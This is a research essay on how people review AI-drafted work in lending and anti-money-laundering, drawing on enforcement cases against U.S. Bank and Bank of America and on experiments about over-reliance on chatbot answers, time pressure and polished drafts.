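None of these studies measured how many errors credit officers caught in a memo written by a language model. Chen and colleagues come closest, because their officers read an AI-generated due-diligence report. But the methods the researchers describe predict risk and profit from data, and they compared the officers' lending terms with the AI's without checking whether officers noticed mistakes in the report.

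Some of the findings should still carry over. Access to the borrower and the documents should help a reviewer however the bank produced the memo. Tiredness and pressure to approve loans should also harm reviews of memos at least as much as reviews of scores, because memos take longer to check.

Lu's most encouraging result may not carry over to memos drafted by a language model. The loan officers he studied did well because they noticed when the algorithm's reasons conflicted. A generated memo justifying a £20 million loan can hide such a conflict, for instance by explaining away a fall in sales in one confident sentence. The reviewer would then lose the clue that made the good overrides possible. The reasons in the memo also may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. A bank could show reviewers the underlying figures and any conflicts between them before they read the prose, but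 that remedy is untested too.

Reviewers may also lose some of the benefit Berg's risk managers got from dealing repeatedly with the same loan officers, because a loan officer may be less able to answer questions about a memo that an AI tool wrote. But a tool used across the whole bank might repeat the same kinds of mistake, and a risk manager could learn to look for them.

Banks could test much of this with Berg's method. Many already require a second approval above some level of risk or loan size. A bank that introduced AI-written memos could compare default rates just above and just below that threshold, before and after the change. If reviewers had become less effective, the drop in defaults at the threshold would shrink. But the method needs a lot of data. One threshold Berg examined had only 686 applications on the side that needed a second approval, which was too few for a statistically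 significant result. A bank that makes a few hundred large business loans a year therefore could not rely on this method alone.

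## Money-laundering alerts: review and escalation under a heavy queue

A large bank reviews far more money-laundering alerts than business loans, but it seldom learns which alerts it judged wrongly. A bad borrower eventually defaults, whereas a money launderer whose alert the bank has closed goes on making payments. Much of the public evidence about alert review therefore comes from American enforcement cases, in which banks had to re-examine activity they had ignored. At U.S. Bank and Bank of America, a great deal of suspicious activity never reached a reviewer, partly because of the cost of staff.

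### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a garden centre deposits about $9,600 in cash on each of eight days in March, then wires most of the money to a company abroad. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so a run of deposits just below that amount may be an attempt to avoid a report. The bank's transaction monitoring software, which compares payments with a set of rules, detects the pattern and generates an alert.

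An analyst reviews the alert alongside the customer's profile and recent payments, then either closes it with a written reason, called a closure rationale, or escalates it to an investigator. The investigator opens a case, goes further back through the account, and writes a narrative explaining who moved the money, how, and why it looks suspicious. A compliance officer reads the narrative and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government. Banks divide this work differently, and some let software decide which alerts become cases.

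The Bank Secrecy Act is the main US anti-money-laundering law, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces it, sets out the Act's reporting test in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America. A bank must report transactions of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds or are designed to evade the Act. It must also report transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or don't fit the customer, unless it knows of a reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". It generally has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting facts that may justify a report. A rationale for closing an alert often has to supply that reasonable explanation, so its quality depends on how well the bank examined the facts.

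The later steps, including the four-eyes check, protect against mistaken escalations much better than mistaken closures. If the analyst escalates the garden centre's alert, an investigator and perhaps a compliance officer will look at it again, but if the analyst closes it, nobody else may ever see it unless the bank rechecks a sample of closed alerts. A mistaken escalation wastes some of a colleague's time, while a mistaken closure can leave a launderer undetected for years.

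### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bank limited its money-laundering alerts to fit its staff, instead of finding enough staff to examine whatever looked suspicious. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank configured its monitoring software to generate a set number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. The software ran 22 rules, and the bank capped the six that produced the most alerts. One employee noted that the number of alerts staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

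In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets but only 30 investigators, and competitors were luring them away with better pay. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer had warned the chief compliance officer in December 2009 that the team was already "stretched dangerously thin", and had forecast 47% more alerts. In April 2010 the anti-money-laundering officer asked to discuss hiring, but the chief compliance officer instead limited monitoring to what the existing team could handle.

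U.S. Bank had tested its alert caps and knew roughly how much suspicious activity they missed. In below-threshold testing, investigators review a sample of alerts that fall just under the limit and would ordinarily go unexamined. In November 2011, staff concluded that, on average, half the transactions they had reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012.

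In addition to the caps, a rule prevented an account from generating a new alert within 90 days of its last one, even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. A limited review in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 worthwhile alerts from just three of the software's rules. In June 2013, a review of wire transfers found that the system had generated alerts on over 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, but the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

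When U.S. Bank later re-examined several six-month periods, it generated more than 24,000 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on over $700 million of suspicious activity. About one in eleven alerts led to a report, a much lower share than in the below-threshold tests, which had sampled activity just below the limit. An analyst working through such a queue would see mostly false alarms, a milder version of the conditions in which radiologists missed so many cancers.

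FinCEN fined the bank $185 million and credited part of the bank's $528 million forfeiture to prosecutors towards that penalty. In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

The bank's review of the software itself was a rubber stamp, though no AI was involved. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had recommended an independent validation, a check that the system worked properly. The manager responsible for the software prepared the validation and asked a colleague to read and sign it, assuring him that by signing he was not claiming to validate anything. The manager explained that an outside review would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that, until a regulator forced the bank to pay for one, "you are sufficient".

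In 2013, employees drafted a presentation warning the chief executive that the alert caps could lead to missed reports and fines. Before the chief executive saw it, the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added good news about the programme. Supervisors at Pinsent Masons were in much the same position when they received an invented rule without the AI tool's warning about it.

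Most of FinCEN's findings concern alerts that no investigator read. They are strong evidence that short-staffed managers let the workload determine which alerts reached a reviewer, but they provide much less evidence about whether the 30 investigators grew careless with the alerts they did see.

### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America. The bank admitted in FinCEN's consent order that it had wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025. In civil cases under this law, wilfulness includes reckless disregard, so the admission does not mean the bank set out to help launderers.

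Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a November commentary, describes the findings on the bank's monitoring system, Event Processor. The system gave each alert points, grouped alerts by customer, and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Investigators generally did not receive individual alerts, so the scoring replaced an analyst's decision about whether to escalate.

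Bank of America based its 20-point threshold on what FinCEN called "stakeholder judgment" and kept it until December 2023. Some high-risk factors were worth only one point. When the bank tested groups that scored just under 20, between 38% and 45% led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), close to what U.S. Bank had found a decade earlier. Yet when Bank of America recalibrated the system in 2021, it lowered the risk weights overall and discussed "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of SARs in its documents.

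In 2023 the bank's global head of financial crimes, unhappy with a test that had exposed gaps in the controls, told a senior manager to repeat it. The second test, nominally a second opinion, concluded that the system was "working as intended". After the bank lowered the threshold, it reviewed past activity and found nearly 8,900 missed SARs, covering almost $4 billion.

Legal 500 reports that the bank expected a lower threshold to double its investigations and require roughly 750 more staff. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the order, puts the expected increase at about 16,000 investigations a month. If both figures are right, the bank was planning for each new employee to handle about 21 investigations a month, or roughly one per working day.

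Staffing was also a problem for cases the software did escalate. The OCC found in December 2024 that the bank lacked suitable thresholds for turning alerts into cases and devoted too few resources to investigating them. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) cites the OCC's later order for a backlog of 200,000 system-generated alerts with no assigned investigator in 2024. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news item based on the OCC's announcement, reports that the bank knew for years that it was failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity to investigators.

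Crowley and Priamursky write that from 2019 to 2023, the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system captured. But Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), published by the same law firm on the same day, describes 18% to 44% as the share of potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no SAR. These measures differ because an investigator can examine a case and properly decide not to report it. The *Roundup* attributes the problem to both a shortage of investigators and software that failed to open cases. Under either definition, the range is a poor baseline for measuring how AI affects human escalation, since software made many of those decisions.

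Staff at the bank did sometimes raise concerns. Legal 500 describes two online car-auction customers that together received more than 680,000 money orders, often in groups totaling just under $3,000, the amount at which a business selling money orders for cash must identify the buyer. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts, citing over 100 money-laundering cases and saying they could not understand where its money came from. The team that managed the relationship objected that it was "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a mitigation plan instead. The reviewers had reached a clear conclusion, but colleagues with a commercial interest in the customer got it softened, so more accurate alerts or better-written narratives would not have fixed the problem.

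For several years, law enforcement inquiries, subpoenas and other outside events prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. These outsiders acted as a check on the bank, much as opposing lawyers did when they found false citations in court filings. But they are a less dependable check, because the police ask only about customers they already suspect, while an opposing lawyer reads the whole filing.

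### When software closes the alert

The point system left alerts below a threshold, whereas software at a smaller bank, Community Federal Savings Bank, closed alerts. In an order made public on 21 May 2026, the OCC found faults in the logic, data and methodology of the bank's automated triage, which sorts alerts before people see them. The software closed a very high percentage of all alerts, including some that it should have passed to further review.

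The OCC's finding was narrower than National Law Review's *The OCC's Recent Consent Order Is a Warning for Community Banks* (2026) suggests. The article gives the impression that every alert the software closed deserved escalation. Since most alerts are false alarms, good triage would also close a very high percentage of them, so, as with override rates in lending, the percentage alone doesn't show whether the system is accurate. The OCC ordered the bank to look back for suspicious activity it had not reported, which should give a better idea of how many closures were wrong. A spokesperson told American Banker that work to fix the problems was "well underway" (*Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*).

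Crowley and Priamursky describe another kind of automatic closure at Bank of America. After an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, the system released later payments whose alerts matched the same criteria. One analyst's decision could therefore become a standing instruction without a written explanation. They add that the bank's systems followed fixed rules, but that it is unclear whether the bank used AI.

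All three banks also had weak checks on the software. U.S. Bank's validation was a sham. The OCC found that Bank of America's audit function had missed long-standing problems, and that Community Federal's internal auditor had left high-risk areas out of its tests. A bank that trains its analysts to question every alert can still miss thousands of cases if nobody properly tests the software that selects the alerts.

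### What AI drafts along the way

Generative AI can now draft text at almost every step. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists investigation summaries, timelines, links between people and companies, draft case narratives, and database searches requested in ordinary language. For the garden centre, a system could summarise the deposits, place them on a timeline with the wire transfer, propose a reason to close the alert, or draft the narrative for a SAR.

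*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one such system in use. It looks for money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. The first version gave analysts the probability that an account belonged to a mule, with a chart of SHAP values, which show how much each piece of data raised or lowered the score. Analysts found the charts slow to interpret, so the developers had a language model turn the values into a short text. An analyst would then read about a sudden spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term level, instead of seeing a technical label and the number +0.34.

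Analysts reported that the text helped them form a first hypothesis sooner about whether an alert deserved a deeper look. That is useful for people with a long queue, but self-reported speed doesn't show whether the hypothesis was right or whether the analyst looked for evidence against it. The text also explains why the model gave a high score, but that doesn't establish what the customer did. If the high score came from a spike caused by the sale of a house, the text would explain the score accurately even though the suspicion was mistaken.

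The same paper cites two studies in support of its approach. In one, by Cedro and Martens, over 90% of non-experts rated narratives based on SHAP values as convincing. In the other, by Zytek and colleagues, users preferred AI narratives to charts. But a convincing explanation helps a second reviewer only if wrong explanations are less convincing. Trained analysts may also be harder to convince than the non-experts in the first study.

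In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to draft the SAR narrative itself. They identify three weaknesses of language models in this work: invented facts, poor matching of activity to known types of crime, and poor explanations of their output. A bank could catch an invented deposit by comparing the narrative with the account records. A mistaken crime type is harder to catch because every figure may be right. If a draft attributes the garden centre's deposits to simple tax evasion when the money comes from drug sales, the report's readers may pursue the wrong offence.

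In their system, a second AI component judges the quality of the draft, and human investigators then review and refine it. Naik and colleagues, who developed the system, claim that it produces reports significantly faster and more accurately than traditional methods. Even if they are right, the accuracy of the drafts is a separate question from how many of the remaining errors investigators catch. The automatic check might even weaken the human review if investigators relax because the draft has already passed, as Poulton did in Cork v Smith.

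To test the reviewers, a bank could give investigators a set of drafts, some containing deliberate errors of each kind, without saying which drafts had them. It could then compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had only the account records. The test would need to include alerts that deserve escalation but whose drafts make a plausible case for closure, because wrongly closing an alert ends the review.

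### How a closure rationale might affect escalation

Suppose the AI drafts this rationale for the garden centre: the rise in cash deposits is consistent with seasonal trade in early spring, and the customer has no previous alerts. Both statements may be true, but they do not explain why every deposit was just under $10,000 or why most of the money went abroad.

Without the draft, the analyst would have to explain either decision in writing, and while writing a reason to close the alert might notice that the season doesn't account for the amounts. The draft lets the analyst close the alert with a click, but to keep it open the analyst has to work out what is wrong with a reasonable-sounding paragraph and write that down, perhaps for a manager who will see both versions. A vague suspicion might once have been enough to pass the alert on, but it can look weak beside a finished argument.

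This is a hypothesis about analysts' behaviour. Neither the analysts' comments about the money-mule system nor the enforcement cases test it, since the enforcement cases involve fixed rules and missing staff. Some of the lending evidence is against it. The Chinese loan officers approved many loans that the AI had recommended refusing, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment barely followed its grades. But those people had to choose a borrower or an applicant anyway, while an analyst who accepts a drafted closure can move straight on to the next alert. The Chinese officers made worse decisions at busy times, which suggests that analysts would be more likely to accept the draft when the queue is long.

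The effect should also depend on which conclusion the AI drafts. The money-mule narratives describe risk factors, which support suspicion, so an analyst who relied on them too heavily would probably escalate too many alerts. This would add to the investigators' queue and might make serious cases harder to spot, but a second person would still look at each alert. An alert closed because of an AI draft would not get this second review. A bank could have the AI list the facts for and against suspicion and leave the conclusion to the analyst, although this would save the analyst less time.

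Another approach is to check whether the rationale depends on the evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) combines AI triage with counterfactual checks, which change a fact to see whether the conclusion changes too. If the bank moved the garden centre's deposits to November and the system still classed them as seasonal, this time attributing them to Christmas tree sales, the bank would have little reason to trust its explanation. These checks test only the draft, so the bank would still need to find out how its analysts use it.

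A bank with thousands of alerts could run a fairly simple experiment on its analysts. It could randomly give some alerts a drafted rationale and leave others without one, then have experienced investigators examine a sample of the closed alerts from both groups without seeing the drafts. If the hypothesis is right, the investigators would find more alerts that should have been escalated among those closed with a draft than among those closed without one. A lower escalation rate with drafts would not be enough evidence, because the drafts might be helping analysts dismiss false alarms correctly.

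### What AI could do for the queue

Comparing AI-assisted review with careful human review can understate the benefit of AI when the real alternative is no review. At U.S. Bank, most of the 57,000 customers with wire-transfer alerts got no review, and at Bank of America 200,000 alerts had no investigator. An AI summary that helped an analyst spend five useful minutes on each would have been an improvement, even if the analyst trusted it too much, because a tired analyst still catches some of the launderers who would get through if nobody opened the alert.

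*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes manual drafting of SARs as slow, subjective and inconsistent, and says it causes late filings and reports of variable quality. Investigators who spend less time typing out account histories could spend more on the hard cases. Bank of America expected its investigations to double, so if AI had halved the time each one took, the bank might have needed hardly any extra people instead of 750. That would have made the lower threshold much easier to accept.

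A bank might not spend the saved time on hard cases. U.S. Bank kept its caps because they let it employ fewer people, and according to Legal 500, FinCEN found that Bank of America had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. A bank with the same priorities could use AI to cut analysts until the queue was as long as before. The remaining analysts would each have more alerts, and probably more reason to accept the drafts. Whether AI makes review more thorough therefore depends heavily on how many analysts the bank keeps, which has little to do with the quality of the tool.

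AI could also make unexamined alerts harder to find. In 2024, Bank of America had 200,000 alerts without an investigator, and anyone with access to the figures could see there was a problem. If an AI system had drafted a sensible-looking reason to close each alert, and hurried analysts had accepted them, there would have been no backlog to see. Someone would have had to reopen a sample of the files and check the payments to find the wrong closures. U.S. Bank abandoned much the same kind of test when it didn't like the results.

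## Experiments on polish, trust and time pressure

Enforcement orders can't show whether a hurried analyst is more likely to accept a plausible AI draft, because nobody knows what the same analyst would have done with more time or a rougher draft. Experiments can test this more directly by giving some people a right answer and others a wrong one, or by giving half of them a time limit. There is now good experimental evidence that people adopt wrong AI answers they could have checked. The evidence that time pressure makes this worse is weaker than it first appears, and the evidence on the effect of polish is mostly indirect.

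### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven short problems that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents.

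A chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside the problems, and participants could use it as much or as little as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. It gave a short explanation with either answer and presented the wrong one confidently.

In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory had no chatbot and 238 had one. Those without it got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

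The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one and people without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the wrong answers only affected people who opened the chat, they lowered accuracy on those problems by about 27 percentage points, which is still a lot. Checking the price of the ball takes one addition, which is even less work than looking up the insolvency rule in Cork v Smith.

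Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They infer the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, so someone who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed would also count as having surrendered. But such cases can't explain why accuracy was lower with wrong advice than with no chatbot.

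The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. For a bank or law firm, this may matter as much as the errors, because a confident reader has less reason to escalate.

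It is hard to know how much of this applies to a partner or a credit officer. The participants had no professional duty to get the answers right, and they asked the chatbot for help themselves, which made them more like Lawyer A than the supervisors. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoy effortful thinking, did better when the advice was wrong, while people who trusted AI more did worse. But none of these traits amounts to expertise in a field such as insolvency law. The banking and personnel staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment barely followed the AI's grades, so professionals may behave quite differently.

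### Thirty seconds per problem

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot available for every problem except one, which Shaw and Nave placed at random as a comparison. They gave 228 of them 30 seconds per problem and the other 257 as long as they wanted. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Participants and advice | No time limit | 30 seconds |
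|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the problem without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who opened the chat at most once | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| People who opened it at least twice, right advice | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| People who opened it at least twice, wrong advice | 20.4% | 12.1% |

When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, time pressure cut accuracy by 13.5 points both without a chatbot and with one that was right. Correct advice raised accuracy so much that hurried people who had it did much better than unhurried people without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI can protect people from the effects of time pressure, but the advice did not reduce those effects. The groups in the table also chose how often to use the chat, so they may have differed in other ways.

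More important for review, there is little sign that the timer made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Among people who opened the chat, those with unlimited time followed 74.6% of the wrong answers, and those with 30 seconds followed 72.3%. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well people distinguished good advice from bad.

Time pressure only slightly increased the share of people who followed a wrong answer, although the pooled analysis found that it increased cognitive surrender (odds ratio 3.19, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88). That analysis compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then found the right one. Time pressure cut the second group by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. About 8 of those points went to people who did not follow the wrong answer but still got the problem wrong,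 so by subtraction the share who followed it rose by only about 4 points, to 80%.

A reviewer who rejects a wrong answer has done their job even if they don't find the right one, whereas someone solving a puzzle has to find it. Poulton only had to refuse to approve a letter that quoted a rule she couldn't find; she didn't need to know which rule governed release. By that standard, the timer did hardly any harm, although some of the people who seemed to reject the wrong answer may have just run out of time. In an office, a reviewer who runs out of time may well approve the draft.

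A 30-second countdown is also very different from a credit officer's afternoon with six memos to read. Deadlines at work usually let people choose which document to skimp on, and tiredness builds up over hours. The Chinese loan officers' worse decisions at busy times are better evidence of the effects of ordinary workload.

### Rewards and feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would resist wrong advice if they had a reason to. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave 238 of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also told these participants immediately after each problem whether their answer was correct. The other 212 received neither rewards nor feedback.

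This raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected, among those who opened the chat, from 20.0% to 42.3%. The rewarded group also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of every answer. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and they got only 45.5% of problems right when the chatbot was wrong, against 81.0% when the chatbot was right.

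Rewards and feedback also raised accuracy on the problem without a chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so much of the benefit probably came from people trying harder in general, which would help a review team too. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. That matters for employers because money is easy to offer and feedback often isn't. Someone who learns straight away that the chatbot's last answer was wrong has a reason to check the next one, but an analyst who wrongly closes a money-laundering alert may never find out.

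Professional liability is a much larger incentive than 20 cents, but a solicitor faces a small chance of public criticism or worse, usually months later. Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the topics for future research, so a bank can't infer from their results what putting an approver's name on a memo would achieve. Poulton and Cottee faced professional liability and had a duty to supervise, but they still missed the false rule.

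### Whether better AI makes reviewers try less

The money-and-feedback experiment suggests that effort matters. In Dell'Acqua's earlier model, attention falls as AI improves. An AI tool gives a signal about whether a job candidate is good, and the reviewer uses it to estimate the probability, P, that they are. Being right is worth 1, and checking the candidate properly reduces the payoff by C, which is less than one half. The reviewer checks only if P lies between C and 1 − C.

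Suppose C is 0.1. If the signal leaves the reviewer 85% sure that a candidate is good, checking is worthwhile, and in the model it always reveals the truth. If a better tool leaves the reviewer 95% sure, checking is no longer worthwhile, and 5% of such decisions will be wrong. The errors come from tools that are neither useless nor perfect, because the reviewer always checks with a useless tool and doesn't need to with a perfect one.

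The model depends heavily on the assumption that checking always works. Dell'Acqua chose it for simplicity and argues that a more realistic version would have the same basic tension. The model also suggests that liability would delay the loss of attention until the tool got better, but would not prevent it. When a mistake could end a career, the effort of checking is small by comparison, so C might fall to 0.01, and the reviewer would keep checking until 99% sure.

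To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, to assess 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew which candidates were good at maths. One group of recruiters got no recommendations, and the other three got recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told the recruiters how accurate their tool was, let them practise with feedback, and then scored their assessments of the last 32 applications, which they completed without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

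Recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application than those with the 85% tool, and clicked on more of the candidate's details. They also followed the recommendations less often and made somewhat better decisions. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included how confident the recruiters were, but not on the plain measure of right and wrong decisions.

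Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates accuracy rates from the paper's regression results, assuming a linear model. He puts recruiters' accuracy at 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one, so both tools helped a little. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, instead claims that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse even than those with no AI.

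These estimates also make "falling asleep at the wheel" a slightly odd description. If the recruiters had accepted every recommendation from the better tool, they would have been right about 85% of the time. They actually scored about 74% because they overrode the tool and were often wrong to do so. Collins concludes that an employer should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable when people have no useful information of their own, but less persuasive for a credit memo, where a reviewer can phone the borrower or open the accounts.

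Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. Some of the effect may have come from the instructions, which described the better tool as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and used slightly different wording about mistakes. If so, a bank with an excellent tool could keep its staff more alert by describing the tool modestly, without replacing it with a worse one.

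Later work has not settled the matter. Shaw and Nave varied the chatbot's answers from problem to problem, so they didn't compare people given a reliable chatbot with people given an unreliable one. They cite an observational study of doctors by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that relying on AI repeatedly can make people perform worse without it, but losing a skill is different from making less effort. Lu's loan officers, however, still improved on a very accurate algorithm.

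Dell'Acqua's recruiters were among the participants closest to professional reviewers, since they were doing their usual kind of work for pay. Experience did not clearly protect them, as the more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75% tool but worse with the more accurate ones. However, each was hired for only one hour, none had to sign anything, and a wrong decision cost them at most part of a $20 bonus. They also assessed recommendations rather than written drafts, so polish was not a factor.

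### How people treat finished-looking output

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked more directly at finished-looking drafts by analysing 9,830 conversations between users and its AI model, Claude, from one week in January. In about one in eight, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table compares what users did in these conversations and in the rest.

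| What the user did | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Specified the format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Refined the work over several messages | 94.1% | 84.5% |

Users who got an artifact gave more instructions and did less visible checking. Fact-checking was already rare, so a small drop in percentage points amounted to a relative decline of about 40%. Questioning also dropped by only a small number of percentage points, a relative decline of about a fifth.

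The gap probably isn't due to shorter conversations. Users who refined their work over several messages questioned Claude more often than those who didn't (17.9% against 3.2%), and people refined artifacts more than other output. If refinement were the only factor, users would have questioned Claude in about 17% of the conversations with artifacts, but they did so in 13%.

These data are observational, and people who asked for artifacts may have wanted different things from those who didn't. Somebody designing a web page has fewer facts to check than somebody asking about tax. Anthropic suggests this explanation, and adds that users may have tested their code or shown a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. Missing those outside checks is a serious gap for a law firm, because an associate might ask Claude for an advice note, copy it into Word and spend the afternoon checking the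 cases on Westlaw, and the index would record no fact-checking.

Anthropic also used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4, to code whether each of 11 behaviours was present in each conversation. The only manual review it describes covered 200 chats that its screening had excluded, so the accuracy of the coding is hard to judge. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in how people see it. But the finding that customers check Claude's most finished-looking output least is not especially flattering, so it is hard to see why the company would have invented it.

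The index covers the person who asks for the draft, so it is more relevant to Lawyer A than to Poulton or Cottee. If drafters check finished-looking output less, more errors will reach the second reader, but conversations with Claude can't show whether the second reader also checks less. The sample probably leaned towards early adopters, and Anthropic doesn't separate professionals with an approval duty from students or hobbyists.

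### What conference reviewers reported and what researchers measured

Academic peer reviewers are closer to professional checkers because they have relevant expertise and take responsibility for a written judgement, often while short of time. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft or Google, which sell AI models.

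One of the conference's two policies banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. They also randomly assigned a policy to some reviewers who were willing to follow either one. Then, for 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, they compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper.

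The policies made almost no difference to the outcomes. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and reviewers' confidence was nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs, the senior academics who oversee reviewers, rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Length may account for about half of that advantage, and the comparison of reviews of the same paper found no difference in quality.

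In an anonymous survey afterwards, about 76% of reviewers who had used a language model believed it had improved their reviews, and 57% felt more confident in their evaluations. Nearly 84% said they had read and verified its output "very" or "extremely" carefully, though Kim and colleagues point out that nobody observed them doing so. The survey excluded people the conference had caught breaking the ban and overrepresented reviewers who had won the conference's top award, so the respondents were probably more careful than average.

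The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiment compared policies and many reviewers ignored theirs. In the survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, AI-detection software classed 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the ban changed the behaviour of only some reviewers, the experiment would understate the effect of using AI. Even so, people's belief that AI improved their work is a poor substitute for measuring the work.

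The experiment also didn't measure whether reviewers found mistakes, so it could have missed a fall in detection, especially if detection was poor to begin with. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier test at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If that rate is close to normal, using AI can't lower detection much further. GPT-4 could identify certain flaws in the same test, so AI might even improve detection.

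Another randomised study they cite, by Thakkar and colleagues, supports that possibility. It covered more than 20,000 reviews for a 2025 conference and gave some reviewers automated feedback on their reviews. Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The order of work may matter, because these reviewers had formed a view before the AI commented, while a partner who receives an AI-drafted letter starts with the AI's view.

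The ICML survey supports the idea that workload pressure encourages people to rely on AI. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed heavy reviewing loads and lack of time. These explanations deserve the same caution as a lawyer's excuse to a judge, because they come from people who had just admitted breaking or bending a rule. But the survey was anonymous, so the respondents had less to gain by making excuses than a lawyer would.

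Peer reviewers can also face sanctions. The conference rejected 497 papers because reviewers who had written or co-written them broke the ban. But it punished them for using AI, and a reviewer who reads carefully but misses a flaw usually faces no penalty. A credit officer who approves a bad loan, by contrast, may have to explain it two years later. Most papers also have several reviewers, whereas the partner who signs a letter may be the last person to read it before it goes out.

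### The same error in a rough draft

None of these studies showed the same error to some people in a polished draft and to others in a rough one. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, right and wrong answers both came with a short explanation, so the results show that people followed confident advice, but not how much the confidence mattered. The answer "10 cents" might have misled people just as often without an explanation.

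The closest this research comes to testing polish is an experiment on length, which Kim and colleagues cite. At another machine learning conference in 2022, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened some reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher. This is good evidence that knowledgeable readers can mistake the appearance of thoroughness for quality. But the evaluators were rating reviews, not looking for false statements, so a credit officer might admire a padded memo and still notice that the profit figure was wrong.

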